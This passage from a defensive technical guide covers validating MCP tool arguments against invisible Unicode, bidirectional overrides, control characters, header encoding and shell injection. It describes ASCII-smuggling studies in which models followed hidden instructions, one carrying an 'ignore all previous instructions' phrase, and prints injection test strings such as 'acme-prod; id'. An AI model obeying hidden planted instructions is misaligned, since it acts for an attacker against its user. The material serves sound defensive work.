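"acme-prod\u200b".strip() == "acme-prod"             # False
```

Normalization leaves the zero-width space in place. `strip` removes only whitespace, and Python does not count this character as whitespace, despite its name.

An invisible character in an identifier makes a lookup fail, as a Cyrillic lookalike does, and a tool that creates workspaces may create a second `acme-prod`. paultendo gives a similar example for user accounts, in which a database stores `admin` with a zero-width space between the d and the m as a new name.

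The byte order mark usually gets into a name by accident. Some editors put one at the start of every UTF-8 file they save. If a tool reads a list of workspaces from such a file without removing the mark, only the first name fails. Joining two files can leave a mark in the middle of the text.

Invisible characters also defeat block-lists. Microsoft (2026) describes a phishing campaign that put one tag character inside words such as "funding" so that email filters searching for those words would miss them. Microsoft's rule for detecting tag characters matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Microsoft's own filters still caught over 99% of the messages by other means, such as the sender's reputation, but a block-list for identifiers is often the only check. Suppose the hosting company lists `acme-prod` among the workspaces that the assistant must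 never restart. The same name with a tag character inside it does not match the list, and if a later component deletes that character, the name becomes that of the protected workspace. This is one reason to reject such a name instead of cleaning it.

The Unicode property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point is a better test for invisible characters than the general category Cf, which programmers often use. JavaScript regular expressions support the property as `\p{Default_Ignorable_Code_Point}`. Cf leaves out some invisible characters and includes some visible ones. Variation selectors and the combining grapheme joiner (U+034F), an invisible character that keeps accents in a fixed order, belong to category Mn, along with accents. The Arabic number sign (U+0600) belongs to Cf but is visible.

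Even a test that correctly detects tag characters can reject legitimate text. Microsoft's first rule flagged every tag character, so it repeatedly raised false alarms on the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales. The Welsh flag, for example, is a black flag emoji followed by tag characters that spell `gbwls` and a closing tag.

The two ranges of variation selectors together contain 256 characters, one for each possible value of a byte, so a run of them can encode any file. Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code* reports that attackers used them in March 2026 to hide malicious code in at least 151 repositories. (The article calls them private-use characters, which are a different category.) The hidden code could not run by itself, so the attackers also had to add a small visible program that decoded and executed it. Hidden text in a tool argument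 also does nothing unless something decodes it, but it still takes up space. `acme-prod` followed by a thousand variation selectors looks nine characters long, but a length limit of 32 code points will reject it.

### Names that change order on screen

Software normally stores text in the order in which people read it. When a program displays the text, Unicode's bidirectional algorithm arranges Latin letters from left to right and Hebrew or Arabic letters from right to left. The algorithm sometimes needs help with mixed text, and writers can supply it with direction controls:

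- Marks (U+200E, U+200F and U+061C) behave like invisible letters that have a direction.
- Embeddings (U+202A and U+202B) start a passage with its own direction, and U+202C ends it.
- Overrides (U+202D and U+202E) force every character in a passage to run one way, including Latin letters. U+202C ends these too.
- Isolates (U+2066 to U+2068) start a passage with its own direction and keep it from affecting the order of the text around it. U+2069 ends them.

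Overrides can make an ordinary Latin name misleading. Take this string, with the invisible character written as its code point:

`acme-` + U+202E + `dorp`

The override makes the last four letters run from right to left, so the screen shows `acme-prod`. A user who sees this in an approval dialog will think the tool is about to restart `acme-prod`, but the server receives a ten-character name that ends in `dorp`.

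A right-to-left override (U+202E) reverses the displayed text until its closing character (U+202C) or the end of the paragraph. For example, a workspace named `acme-<U+202E>dorp` appears as `acme-prod`. If a log records that this workspace was "restarted by alice", the override also reverses the rest of the line, and a reader sees `acme-ecila yb detratser prod`. An attacker can prevent this by ending the name with U+202C.

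The same problem occurs in source code. As paultendo recounts, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson disclosed the Trojan Source attack in 2021, in which direction controls make a reviewer see code in a different order from the one the compiler processes. The disclosure led to two entries in the CVE catalogue of known security flaws, CVE-2021-42574 for direction controls and CVE-2021-42694 for lookalike letters. Compilers and editors soon added defences: the Rust compiler now rejects direction controls in comments and string literals by default, the GCC compiler warns about ones that lack a closing character, and the editor Visual Studio Code makes them visible. A tool argument needs its own check because these defences cover code that people write and compile, while the argument arrives when the program is already running.

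### Comparing names in display order

The basic skeleton steps do not catch the reversed name because they remove the override but leave the letters in their stored order. The result is `acrne-dorp` instead of `acrne-prod`, so the test finds no match.

UTS 39 handles this with a function called bidiSkeleton, which takes a name and the direction of the paragraph that will contain it. The function works as follows:

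1. Put the characters in display order, using the bidirectional algorithm.
2. Move accents and other combining marks back to their place after the letter, since reversing right-to-left text puts them before it.
3. Replace characters that flip in right-to-left text, such as brackets, with their mirror images.
4. Compute the basic skeleton of the result.

For the reversed name, step 1 produces `acme-prod` and step 4 produces `acrne-prod`, so the test now finds the match.

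Two names can also collide on screen without any direction controls. Davis and Suignard give a pair of strings as an example:

- Latin A, the digit 1, a less-than sign, and the Hebrew letter shin with a dot
- Greek Alpha, shin with a dot, a greater-than sign, and the digit 1

In a left-to-right paragraph, the algorithm moves the second string's digit and sign to the left of the shin and flips the sign, so the two strings look the same. They look different in a right-to-left paragraph, while other pairs look the same only there. The standard uses the left-to-right version of the test when the direction is unknown, but a chat application with a Hebrew interface should run the right-to-left version too.

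Davis and Suignard also offer a shortcut. In a left-to-right paragraph, a name with no right-to-left letters can go straight to step 4. As worded, the shortcut fails on `acme-` + U+202E + `dorp`, which qualifies because its letters are all Latin, even though U+202E is a direction control. A program that uses the shortcut must first check that the name contains no direction controls.

Most applications can forbid direction controls in identifiers, because Hebrew and Arabic words display correctly without them. UTS 39's profile for email addresses forbids them in the part before the @ sign. In the display name, which is free text, it permits only the three direction marks. Even without direction controls, a right-to-left name can change the order of the words around it in a dialog or log. The application can prevent this by adding an isolate (U+2068) before the name and its closing character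 (U+2069) after it when displaying the text, without changing the stored name.

### Hidden instructions in the model's input

Each printable ASCII character has an invisible counterpart among Unicode's tag characters, so an attacker can hide a sentence in a web page that a model will read. Security researchers call this ASCII smuggling. A tool's developer needs to know whether models obey such sentences and what a validator could do about them.

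*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, February 2026) tested five models on 30 trivia questions, each containing a hidden instruction to give a different answer. One version hid the instruction in tag characters, and the other encoded each letter as eight zero-width characters representing binary digits. The system prompt contained either no hint, a list of the code points involved, or full decoding rules. A further version combined the full rules with a hidden instruction to ignore all previous instructions. Each model answered with and without a tool for running Python code, producing 8,308 outputs in total. The table gives the share of answers that contained only the hidden answer, averaged over both encodings and all hint levels.

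| Model | Without the code tool | With the code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

The code tool made a large difference because a model could decode the message with a few lines of Python. But these averages depend heavily on the hints. With no hint, compliance was at most 1.1% without the tool and between 0% and 11% with it. Graves put the hints in the system prompt. An attacker who controls only a web page cannot edit that prompt, so the figures without hints apply to that attacker.

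The two providers' models also differed in which encoding they could read. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction written in tags but only 48% to 68% of those in zero-width characters. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none of the tags. Graves suggests that differences in tokenizers or training data may be the cause.

Some newer models, which the study did not cover, do follow hidden text without a hint. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) presents a way for teachers to catch students who paste an assignment into a chatbot. The assignment contains an instruction, written in tags, that tells the model to add a reminder about academic honesty and a fixed code to its answer. In August 2026, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each followed the instruction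 in all six trials. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to it, probably because OpenAI removes tags before the text reaches the model. Claude Opus 5 warned the user that the message contained hidden instructions and said it had not acted on them.

Aiersilan and colleagues also rate Claude 4 as complying every time, which is hard to reconcile with Graves's results. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. A model can add a line to an essay and still do what the user asked, whereas Graves's instruction conflicted with the user's question, and a response counted as compliance only if it left out the correct answer. The rating also covers three generations of Claude together and draws partly on other people's reports.

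In another test, they told the models not to add reminders, codes or extra lines. Grok 4.5 still followed the hidden instruction in five of six trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all six. Telling a model to return only a workspace name is therefore a weak defence. Telling the models to treat the pasted text as data worked much better, with one failure in sixteen trials across the three models.

Neither study examined tool arguments. If hidden text causes a model to restart `acme-staging` instead of `acme-prod`, the model will most likely write `acme-staging` in plain ASCII. The argument then matches the `workspace` pattern, and a search for invisible characters finds nothing. To catch this attack, software has to inspect the text before it reaches the model. The validator can only limit the damage, for example by checking whether the user is allowed to restart that workspace.

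Invisible characters are more likely to get into the argument itself by copying. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which three chatbots were asked to repeat text containing 130 different invisible characters. When the text was typed into the chat, DeepSeek and Le Chat reproduced all 130 and ChatGPT reproduced 32. When the text came in a file, ChatGPT reproduced 33. The tags block has 97 assigned characters, and 130 minus 97 is 33, so ChatGPT was probably filtering out tags and letting nearly everything else through. Such a filter would not stop a zero-width space.

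When Le Chat received the characters in a file, it wrote out their escape codes instead. A tool could therefore receive `acme\u200b-prod` with a real backslash followed by five ordinary characters. Li and colleagues tested chat replies, not tool calls, but a model generates both in the same way, so a validator's tests should include both the invisible characters and their escape codes. The characters also survived when the researchers posted them on GitHub, Reddit, LinkedIn and Wikipedia, where an assistant might look for a name to copy. PDF files preserved at most 20 of them.

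### Languages that need joiners

It is tempting to delete every invisible character from every name, but some languages need them. Davis and Suignard give three examples:

- In Persian, a certain sequence of six letters means "names". With a zero-width non-joiner before the fifth letter, it means "a letter", and it looks different on the page.
- The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without a non-joiner.
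- The Sinhala name for Sri Lanka needs a zero-width joiner to display the "Sri" part correctly.

Emoji also use joiners. The emoji for a woman at a computer consists of a woman, a joiner and a laptop. A file tool that deletes joiners and non-joiners may fail to find a file whose name contains one, or may open the wrong file. In Persian, "a letter" is spelled like "names" but with an invisible non-joiner added, so if a user has a file with each name, a request for "a letter" will open "names".

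The rules in UTS 39 permit joiners only where they normally have a purpose. Two of them involve a virama, a sign in many South Asian scripts that removes a consonant's built-in vowel and often makes the consonant merge with the next one.

| Rule | Character | Where it may appear | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Non-joiner | Between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Arabic script | Persian |
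| A2 | Non-joiner | After a letter with a virama and before another letter | Malayalam |
| B | Joiner | After a letter with a virama, unless a dependent vowel sign follows | Sinhala |

The sequence around the joiner must also be in NFC and use a single script. None of the rules permits a joiner in `acme-prod`, because Latin letters do not connect in this way and have no virama. The rules do not cover emoji, so an application that permits emoji in names has to define and document its own exception.

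These rules reduce the number of lookalike names but don't eliminate them. Tamil needs a joiner in only one case, but the rules permit many other Tamil sequences that look the same with or without it. Davis and Suignard suggest stricter rules for such scripts.

The skeleton test deletes joiners before comparing names, so the Persian words for "names" and "a letter" have the same skeleton even though readers can tell them apart. A server that relies on the test alone will reject one as an identifier if the other is already in use.

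UTS 39's identifier profile permitted both joiners until Unicode 15.0, which made them restricted characters because of their effects on usability and security in programming languages. An application that still needs to allow them must declare a modified profile and apply the rules above. A team that upgrades its Unicode library from an older version may therefore find its validator rejecting Persian or Sinhala names that it used to accept.

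### Escaped names for reviewers and logs

Showing a tool's inputs to the user, as MCP recommends, is of little use if part of the input is invisible. An approval dialog should replace each invisible character with its code point, as Microsoft does when it writes `fun⟨U+E0020⟩ding`. Logs should do the same, because someone who searches for `acme-prod` will not find an entry with a zero-width space in the middle, and if they find it some other way, they will not see why the search failed. An escaped name also survives copying into an email or support ticket, where another program might silently drop the original character.

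In Python, the built-in function `ascii` escapes everything outside ASCII:

```python
print(ascii("acme\u200b-prod"))    # 'acme\u200b-prod'
print(ascii("acme-\u202edorp"))    # 'acme-\u202edorp'
print(ascii("acme\\u200b-prod"))   # 'acme\\u200b-prod'
```

The third name contains a real backslash, like the text that Le Chat produced. `ascii` doubles the backslash, so a reader can tell this name from the first. The similar function `repr` is less suitable because it leaves variation selectors and Cyrillic letters unescaped.

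JSON escapes use UTF-16 units, so a tag character becomes two escapes in a JSON log. For instance, U+E0020 appears as `\udb40\udc20`, so a search of the log for `e0020` will not find it.

The hosting company can escape every non-ASCII character, since none belongs in a workspace name. In a tool with Persian or Japanese users, this would turn ordinary names into unreadable strings of numbers. Such a tool can escape only default-ignorable characters, direction controls and control characters. If a name contains a joiner that the rules permit, the dialog can show the name both with and without escaping, so that the user can read the word and see the joiner's code point.

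## Newlines, null bytes and other control characters

Control characters in an identifier can make software misbehave even if nobody reads the name. Unicode has 65 of them, U+0000 to U+001F and U+007F to U+009F, all in the general category Cc. The ones that cause the most trouble in identifiers are newline (U+000A), carriage return (U+000D), null (U+0000), backspace (U+0008) and escape (U+001B).

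An identifier sent as JSON can still contain control characters. A JSON string can't contain a raw character below U+0020, but a newline in `workspace` can be written as the escape `\n` and a null as `\u0000`. A model can add a newline to a name by accident, just as it can add a trailing space.

### Formats with one item per line

Many text formats put each item on its own line. If a program builds such a text by joining strings, a newline inside a value starts a new item. Suppose the hosting company's server writes its log like this:

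```python
log.write(f"09:13 bob restarted {workspace}\n")
```

If `workspace` contains `acme-test`, a newline and some further text, the log may read:

```
09:13 bob restarted acme-test
09:14 alice deleted acme-prod
```

The second line is indistinguishable from a real entry in the file, so it could mislead an investigator or a program that reads the log and raises alerts. To prevent this, the server can escape the newline by passing the name through `ascii`, or by using a JSON library to write each event as a JSON object.

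Configuration files have the same weakness. Suppose a restart job reads a file with `workspace=acme-prod` on one line and `force=false` on the next. If the workspace value is instead `acme-prod`, a newline and `force=true`, the file sets `force` twice, first to `true` and then to `false`. Many parsers keep the last setting, some keep the first, and Python's `configparser` reports an error by default.

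An HTTP header is also a single line, containing a name, a colon and a value, and an empty line ends the headers. If the server passes `workspace` to an internal service in a header, a line break in the value can add a second header, such as one that sets the user's role to administrator. Two line breaks in a row end the headers early, and the rest of the value becomes part of the body. Many HTTP libraries, including Python's `http.client`, reject such values, but a program that writes requests directly to a network socket doesn't have this protection.

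MCP messages can break in the same way. When a server runs on the user's own machine, the client usually starts it as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) separates these messages with newlines and forbids newlines inside them. A JSON library normally meets this rule unless someone has switched on indented output. A client that pastes `workspace` into a JSON template without escaping it can split the message in two if the value contains a newline.

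Checking only for newlines is not enough, because many programs also treat a lone carriage return as the end of a line. Python, for example, converts it to a newline by default when reading a text file. A name containing a carriage return can therefore pass the check and still be split into two lines when another program reads the file.

Refusing line breaks has very little downside for a tool, except in file names. Linux allows any character in a file name except the slash and null, so a user may have a file with a newline in its name. A tool that lists files one per line will make that file look like two. Programs such as `find` can separate names with a null instead, since no file name contains one.

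### Null bytes

A string in C has no stored length. It ends at the first null byte, and C code ignores whatever follows. Most newer languages store the length and treat null as an ordinary character, so the two can disagree about the same name:

```python
import ctypes

name = b"acme-prod\x00-copy"
len(name)                      # 15
ctypes.c_char_p(name).value    # b'acme-prod'
```

Suppose again that the assistant must never restart `acme-prod`. The 15-byte name does not match that entry in the block-list, but a C library behind the tool will act on `acme-prod` because it stops reading at the null byte. Checks on the end of a name fail too. A validator that requires `.txt` accepts `secrets.env` followed by a null byte and `.txt`, but the C library opens `secrets.env`.

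Modern software blocks the most obvious null-byte attacks. Python's `open` raises an error if a path contains a null byte, and PostgreSQL does not allow one in a text column. The risk is greatest with older C libraries and small in-house wrappers around them.

### Escape sequences in terminals

A terminal interprets some characters as commands, so it is a sink as well as a display. Backspace moves the cursor one place to the left, and the next letter overwrites the old one:

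```python
name = "acme-test" + "\b" * 4 + "prod"
print(name)          # a terminal shows acme-prod
print(ascii(name))   # 'acme-test\x08\x08\x08\x08prod'
```

A coding assistant that asks for approval in a terminal would show its user the wrong workspace here.

The escape character starts longer commands. Escape followed by `[1A` moves the cursor up a line, and escape followed by `[2K` erases the current line. A name containing both can hide the previous log entry from an administrator who prints the log with `cat`. The file still holds both entries, and the viewer `less` shows the escape character as visible text by default. Other sequences change the window title or, in some terminals, write to the clipboard.

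Deleting U+001B does not remove every such command, because some terminals also accept U+009B, a one-character equivalent of escape plus `[`. `ascii` makes both characters visible.

### Less familiar line breaks

Three characters outside ASCII also end a line in some software. U+0085, called next line, comes from IBM mainframes. Unicode added U+2028, the line separator, and U+2029, the paragraph separator, as unambiguous alternatives to the older codes, but few people adopted them. U+0085 can appear by mistake, because the byte 0x85 is an ellipsis in the Windows-1252 character set but U+0085 in the very similar ISO 8859-1. A program that confuses the two turns an ellipsis into a line break.

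Every program in this table treats newline and carriage return as line breaks. They differ on the other three:

| Software | U+0085 | U+2028 | U+2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, reading a text file line by line | No | No | No |
| Python, `str.splitlines` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| JavaScript source code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Node.js 24, `readline` | No | Yes | Yes |
| Java, `BufferedReader.readLine` | No | No | No |
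| YAML 1.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| YAML 1.2 | No | No | No |
| XML 1.1 | Yes | Yes | No |

Two parts of the same Python program can therefore count different numbers of lines in the same text. `splitlines` also splits at five other control characters, including the form feed.

*JSONL truncation bug* (2026), a software project's note about its Gmail connector, describes a bug caused by such a disagreement. The project stored one JSON object per line. JavaScript's `JSON.stringify` leaves U+2028 and U+2029 unescaped, as the JSON standard permits, but from version 24 on, Node's `readline` module splits lines at both characters, so any record containing one of them broke in two. The developers tried nine fixes that addressed only the symptoms before they found the cause.

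A local MCP server that reads its messages with `readline` could lose a tool call in the same way. An attacker probably couldn't use this to forge a call, because every quotation mark inside a JSON string is escaped with a backslash, so a fragment of the string is not a valid request. The server can avoid the problem by splitting its input only at newlines.

The disagreement also affects people who read names. In *Expectations around line ending behavior for U+2028 and U+2029*, a discussion among JavaScript's designers and users, Logan Smyth points out that line numbers in JavaScript error reports count both characters as line breaks, so any tool that reads those reports must do the same. The rules for web page layout treat U+2028 as a forced line break, but Xue (2022), in *Render U+2028 LINE SEPARATOR as a forced line break*, reported that WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, did not display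 it as one. A name containing U+2028 could therefore take up two lines in one browser's approval dialog and one line in another's.

A test for category Cc finds U+0085 but not the two separators, which have categories of their own, Zl and Zp. The default-ignorable property covers none of the three. A tool that accepts names in many scripts can use this test:

```python
import unicodedata

def has_control_or_break(name):
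    return any(unicodedata.category(c) in ("Cc", "Zl", "Zp") for c in name)
```

### Tool arguments in HTTP headers

Since 28 July 2026, MCP itself has been able to put a tool argument into an HTTP header, which is a line-based format. The change comes from Model Context Protocol's proposal *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (2026), also called SEP-2243. Google helped design it, according to the company's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates*.

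The purpose is to make routing cheaper. A load balancer that sends each customer's requests to a different group of machines previously had to decrypt the request and parse its JSON body to find the customer's name. Under the new rules, the client copies the method and the tool's name into headers called `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`. A server can also ask for an argument to be copied by adding a line to the tool's input schema:

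```json
"workspace": {
  "type": "string",
  "x-mcp-header": "Workspace"
}
```

The client must then send `Mcp-Param-Workspace: acme-prod` along with the usual JSON body. Servers may ignore this feature, but clients that use MCP's HTTP transport must support it. It works for strings, integers and booleans.

The server supplies the text after `x-mcp-header` and the client puts it into a header name, so that text can itself be used for injection. The rules forbid spaces, colons, control characters and non-ASCII letters there. A client must exclude from its tool list any tool that breaks these rules.

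### How the client encodes a value

HTTP permits only visible ASCII characters, spaces and tabs in a header value. SEP-2243 has the client prepare each value in this order:

1. Convert the value to a string. Strings stay as they are, integers become decimal digits, and booleans become `true` or `false`.
2. If the string begins or ends with a space or tab, encode it in Base64, because HTTP parsers usually trim such whitespace.
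3. If the string contains any character outside the range U+0020 to U+007E, encode it in Base64.
4. If the string contains a control character, encode it in Base64.

Step 4 is redundant, since every control character is already outside the range in step 3.

Base64 represents bytes with ASCII letters, digits, `+` and `/`, and pads the end with `=` when needed. The client encodes the UTF-8 bytes of the string and puts the result between `=?base64?` and `?=`, which mark it as Base64 for the recipient to decode.

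Take `acme-prod` followed by a newline. Step 1 leaves it alone. Step 2 does too, because it looks only for spaces and tabs. Step 3 finds U+000A, which is out of range, so the client encodes the ten bytes `61 63 6D 65 2D 70 72 6F 64 0A` as `YWNtZS1wcm9kCg==` and sends:

```http
Mcp-Param-Workspace: =?base64?YWNtZS1wcm9kCg==?=
```

The header now occupies one line, and the newline cannot start another.

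The collision rule requires the client to encode any value that already begins with `=?base64?` and ends with `?=`, so that decoding it once gives back the original. Suppose an attacker gets a model to write `=?base64?YWNtZS1wcm9k?=` as the workspace name. All its characters are ordinary ASCII, so a client that applied only the four steps would send it unchanged. A gateway would then decode the header to `acme-prod`, while the body still contained the literal text.

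| Value of `workspace` | Header value |
|---|---|
| `acme-prod` | `acme-prod` |
| `acme-prod` with a trailing space | `=?base64?YWNtZS1wcm9kIA==?=` |
| `acme-prod` with a trailing newline | `=?base64?YWNtZS1wcm9kCg==?=` |
| `аcme-prod` with Cyrillic а | `=?base64?0LBjbWUtcHJvZA==?=` |
| The literal text `=?base64?YWNtZS1wcm9k?=` | `=?base64?PT9iYXNlNjQ/WVdOdFpTMXdjbTlrPz0=?=` |

For string arguments, the whole procedure fits in a short function:

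```python
import base64

def header_value(value):
    plain = all(" " <= c <= "~" for c in value)
    padded = value != value.strip(" \t")
    looks_encoded = value.startswith("=?base64?") and value.endswith("?=")
    if plain and not padded and not looks_encoded:
        return value
    data = base64.b64encode(value.encode("utf-8")).decode("ascii")
    return f"=?base64?{data}?="
```

SEP-2243's working group considered encoding every value, which would have made the collision rule unnecessary. It rejected this because load balancers would have had to decode even simple names like `acme-prod`.

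### Comparing the header with the body

The workspace name in the header may differ from the one in the body. Posta (2026), in *MCP goes stateless with headers. Do you need an MCP-native data plane?*, describes a proxy that reads only headers and permits a single harmless tool. If a request names that tool in its header and a different one in its body, the proxy lets it through.

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, the current specification, requires any server that processes the body to decode each header it recognizes and compare it with the matching value in the body. If they differ, or if a required header is missing, the server must reply with HTTP status 400 and the error code `-32020`, `HeaderMismatch`. It should compare integers as numbers, so that `42` and `42.0` match. Microsoft (2026) describes the body as authoritative in its notes for .NET developers.

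Posta thinks it unwise to rely on the server for this and recommends a gateway that also parses the body, which is the product his article promotes. Parsing the body gives up much of the saving that the headers were meant to bring. If the server rejects every mismatch, a false header can't make it run the wrong tool, but it could still do some damage at the gateway. An attacker who puts another customer's workspace in the header may use up that customer's rate limit, even though the server refuses every request.

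If an argument is absent or null, the client must omit its header. The decoding function in the official C# library, documented in Model Context Protocol's *Class McpHeaderEncoder*, returns null when it cannot decode a header. A server that also represents a missing argument as null might find the two values equal and accept a malformed header. It should treat a failed decoding as an error before it compares the header with the argument.

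### What encoding leaves unsolved

A gateway that doesn't decode headers will miss some of the values its rules are meant to match. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, gives the example of a rule for the region São Paulo. The client encodes the name because of the ã, so a rule written for the plain text never matches.

Encoding can also hide plain ASCII names from a gateway rule. The specification requires clients to encode certain values, but it doesn't forbid encoding others. In one of SEP-2243's test cases, the server decodes an encoded "Hello", which needs no encoding. A hostile client can therefore send `=?base64?YWNtZS1wcm9k?=` in the header and `acme-prod` in the body. The server decodes the header, finds the two match and accepts the request. A gateway rule that blocks `acme-prod` misses the request unless the gateway decodes the header first.

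Körbächer warns that gateways must decode encoded headers, but his sample configuration does not show how. It sends requests to a European server if the region header begins with `eu-` and all others to a default server, so an encoded `eu-west-1` would go to the default server. A gateway that can't decode these headers would do better to refuse any value that begins with `=?base64?`, at least for arguments like `workspace` whose legitimate values never need encoding.

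The gateway must also check which version of MCP the request declares. Before July 2026, MCP did not require servers to compare headers with the body, so a client could declare an older version and send headers that don't match the body. The specification recommends that a gateway reject requests that declare older versions if its rules depend on these headers.

Encoding a value also doesn't make it legitimate. The example with the trailing newline passes the comparison because the header and the body both contain the newline. Once a gateway or server decodes the name, the newline can again split a log entry or configuration file. The validator still has to reject the name, but the `workspace` pattern may fail to, because in some languages `$` also matches just before a final newline.

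Under the Model Context Protocol's security notes for SEP-2243, servers and gateways must not trust these headers for security decisions, so the server must still check the user's permissions when a header contains a customer's ID. Developers should also keep passwords and other secrets out of headers, even in Base64, because anyone who sees the header can decode them.

The notes are less reliable on length. They say the encoding rules cause overlong values to be omitted, but those rules contain no length limit, and another part of the proposal argues against having one. Existing web servers and proxies set their own header limits, from about 4 KB to 128 KB. A server should therefore refuse oversized headers before decoding them, then apply its own limit to the decoded name.

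### Changes since acceptance

Developers who work from SEP-2243 instead of the current specification will get some details wrong. The proposal gave `HeaderMismatch` the code `-32001`. The Model Context Protocol specification later reserved `-32020` to `-32099` for its own errors and left `-32000` to `-32019` to individual implementations, some of which were already using those numbers. `HeaderMismatch` then became `-32020`. In August 2026, Körbächer found the old number still in the C# library's documentation. A client that recognizes only `-32001` will not respond to the new code by fetching the tool's schema again and retrying.

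The specification also restricts where `x-mcp-header` may appear. SEP-2243 allowed it on arguments at any depth in the schema. Now the client must be able to reach the argument through named properties alone, so it can't be an item in a list or part of an either-or choice. This gives each header exactly one possible source in the body.

`Mcp-Name` now follows the same encoding rules as the argument headers. SEP-2243 described encoding only for arguments, although a tool's name or a resource's address can also contain a newline. For this reason, a GitHub proposal to change the official Python library applies the rules to `Mcp-Name`. According to the proposal, a non-ASCII name would otherwise also cause an error and break the request.

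The proposal contradicts itself on whether the `=?base64?` prefix is case-sensitive. Its main text requires lowercase, but one of its test cases requires servers to accept `=?BASE64?`. The current specification requires lowercase, so a server that follows it treats `=?BASE64?` as literal text, which will normally fail to match the body.

The July revision is still current. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next one. Clients that talk to local servers over standard input and output can ignore `x-mcp-header` for now. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) includes a plan to let local servers use the HTTP message format over the same connection, so tools that have never had to handle these headers may need to.

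## Shell syntax, leading hyphens, paths and SQL names

A newline in `workspace` can split a log entry, and in a command line it can start a second command. Several visible characters can do the same. Suppose the hosting company's server restarts a workspace by running a command-line program called `wsctl`, and the programmer builds the command as a single string:

```python
import subprocess

subprocess.run(f"wsctl restart {workspace}", shell=True)
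```

With `shell=True`, Python gives the string to a shell, a program that reads text as commands and starts the programs they name.

### How a shell reads a command line

A Unix shell such as Bash works roughly in this order:

1. It divides the text into words at spaces, and into separate commands at semicolons, newlines, `&` and the pipe character.
2. It expands expressions that start with a dollar sign or stand in backticks. `$HOME` becomes the value of a variable, and `$(...)` becomes the output of the command inside the parentheses.
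3. It splits the results of step 2 at whitespace, except inside double quotes.
4. It replaces patterns such as `acme-*` with the names of matching files.
5. It removes the quotation marks and starts the program with the resulting list of words.

The following test values use `id`, a harmless command that prints the current user's account:

| Value of `workspace` | What the shell does |
|---|---|
| `acme-prod` | Runs `wsctl` with the arguments `restart` and `acme-prod` |
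| `acme-prod; id` | Runs `wsctl`, then runs `id` |
| `acme-prod`, a newline and `id` | Runs `wsctl`, then runs `id` |
| `$(id)` | Runs `id` first and passes its output to `wsctl` |
| `acme-prod > notes` | Writes the output of `wsctl` to a file called `notes` |
| `acme prod` | Passes `acme` and `prod` as two arguments |

The `workspace` pattern rejects all of these except the first. A tool that runs `id` when it receives one of them is not applying the pattern.

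Putting quotation marks around a name is a common fix, but it doesn't always stop the shell from running commands inside the name. The shell still performs command substitution inside double quotes, so `$(id)` still runs. Single quotes prevent all expansion, but a single quote in the name ends the quoted section early. Python's `shlex.quote` adds single quotes and escapes any in the name, but only for Unix shells.

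### Tools that built command strings

An MCP server for Apple's iPhone simulator had a schema that checked only the type of its device identifier. Its `ui_tap` tool taps a point on the simulated screen, and the argument `udid` says which device to use. CIRCL's *GHSA-6F6R-M9PV-67JW* (2025), a copy of GitHub's security advisory, includes the code, simplified here:

```js
{ udid: z.string().optional(), x: z.number(), y: z.number() }
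// ...
exec(`idb ui tap --udid ${udid} ${x} ${y} --json`)
```

`z.string()` accepts any string, and Node's `exec` function starts a shell, so a semicolon in `udid` begins a new command. The advisory also lists `x` and `y` as exploitable, but the schema declares them as numbers and should reject any text. A simulator's identifier is always 32 hexadecimal digits and four hyphens, so a pattern check could have protected `udid` too. The maintainer fixed the flaw in version 1.3.3.

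The same reasoning casts doubt on OSV's *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities. It rates a similar flaw 9.3 out of 10, although the tool's only argument is a port number with a numeric schema. Using `exec` was still bad practice, because a later change to the schema would make injection possible.

`aws-mcp-server`, which runs Amazon cloud commands, checked that a command started with `aws` and did not call certain critical services directly, according to Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025). The test value `aws -h;whoami` passed because it starts with `aws`, and the server ran `whoami` as a second command. NVD's *CVE-2025-5277 Detail* records Snyk's severity score of 9.4 for this flaw, and GCVE (2025) lists every version before 1.3.0 as affected.

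The code Snyk published does not fully explain the result, because it splits the command into a list and runs it without a shell, which would pass `-h;whoami` to `aws` as a single argument. But Snyk shortened the code for publication, and the maintainer's first fix was only partial, so the excerpt may come from a partly fixed version.

Another report, Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) aws-mcp-server AWS CLI Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), has since described a way to run arbitrary code through the server's list of allowed commands. The vendor had rejected the report in December 2025, and the advisory contains too little technical detail to settle the disagreement.

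Arguments that hold paths or URLs can cause the same harm. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Coding-Solo/Godot-Mcp package* (2026) explains that the server for the Godot game engine passed a project path straight to `exec`, which exposed every tool that took such a path. The dangerous value can also come from the server. *MCP-38* describes CVE-2025-6514, in which a malicious server ran commands on the user's machine by sending the client program `mcp-remote` a crafted login URL.

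### Passing a list of arguments

The hosting company can avoid the shell by passing the program's name and arguments as a list:

```python
subprocess.run(["wsctl", "restart", workspace])
```

On Linux and macOS, the operating system passes each item to the program as one argument, so `wsctl` receives `acme-prod; id` as a single name, which matches no workspace.

Node has a separate function for this, `execFile`. Snyk's *Building Secure MCP Servers* compares the two with a tool that looks up JavaScript packages:

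```js
execSync(`npm view ${packageName}`);                // starts a shell
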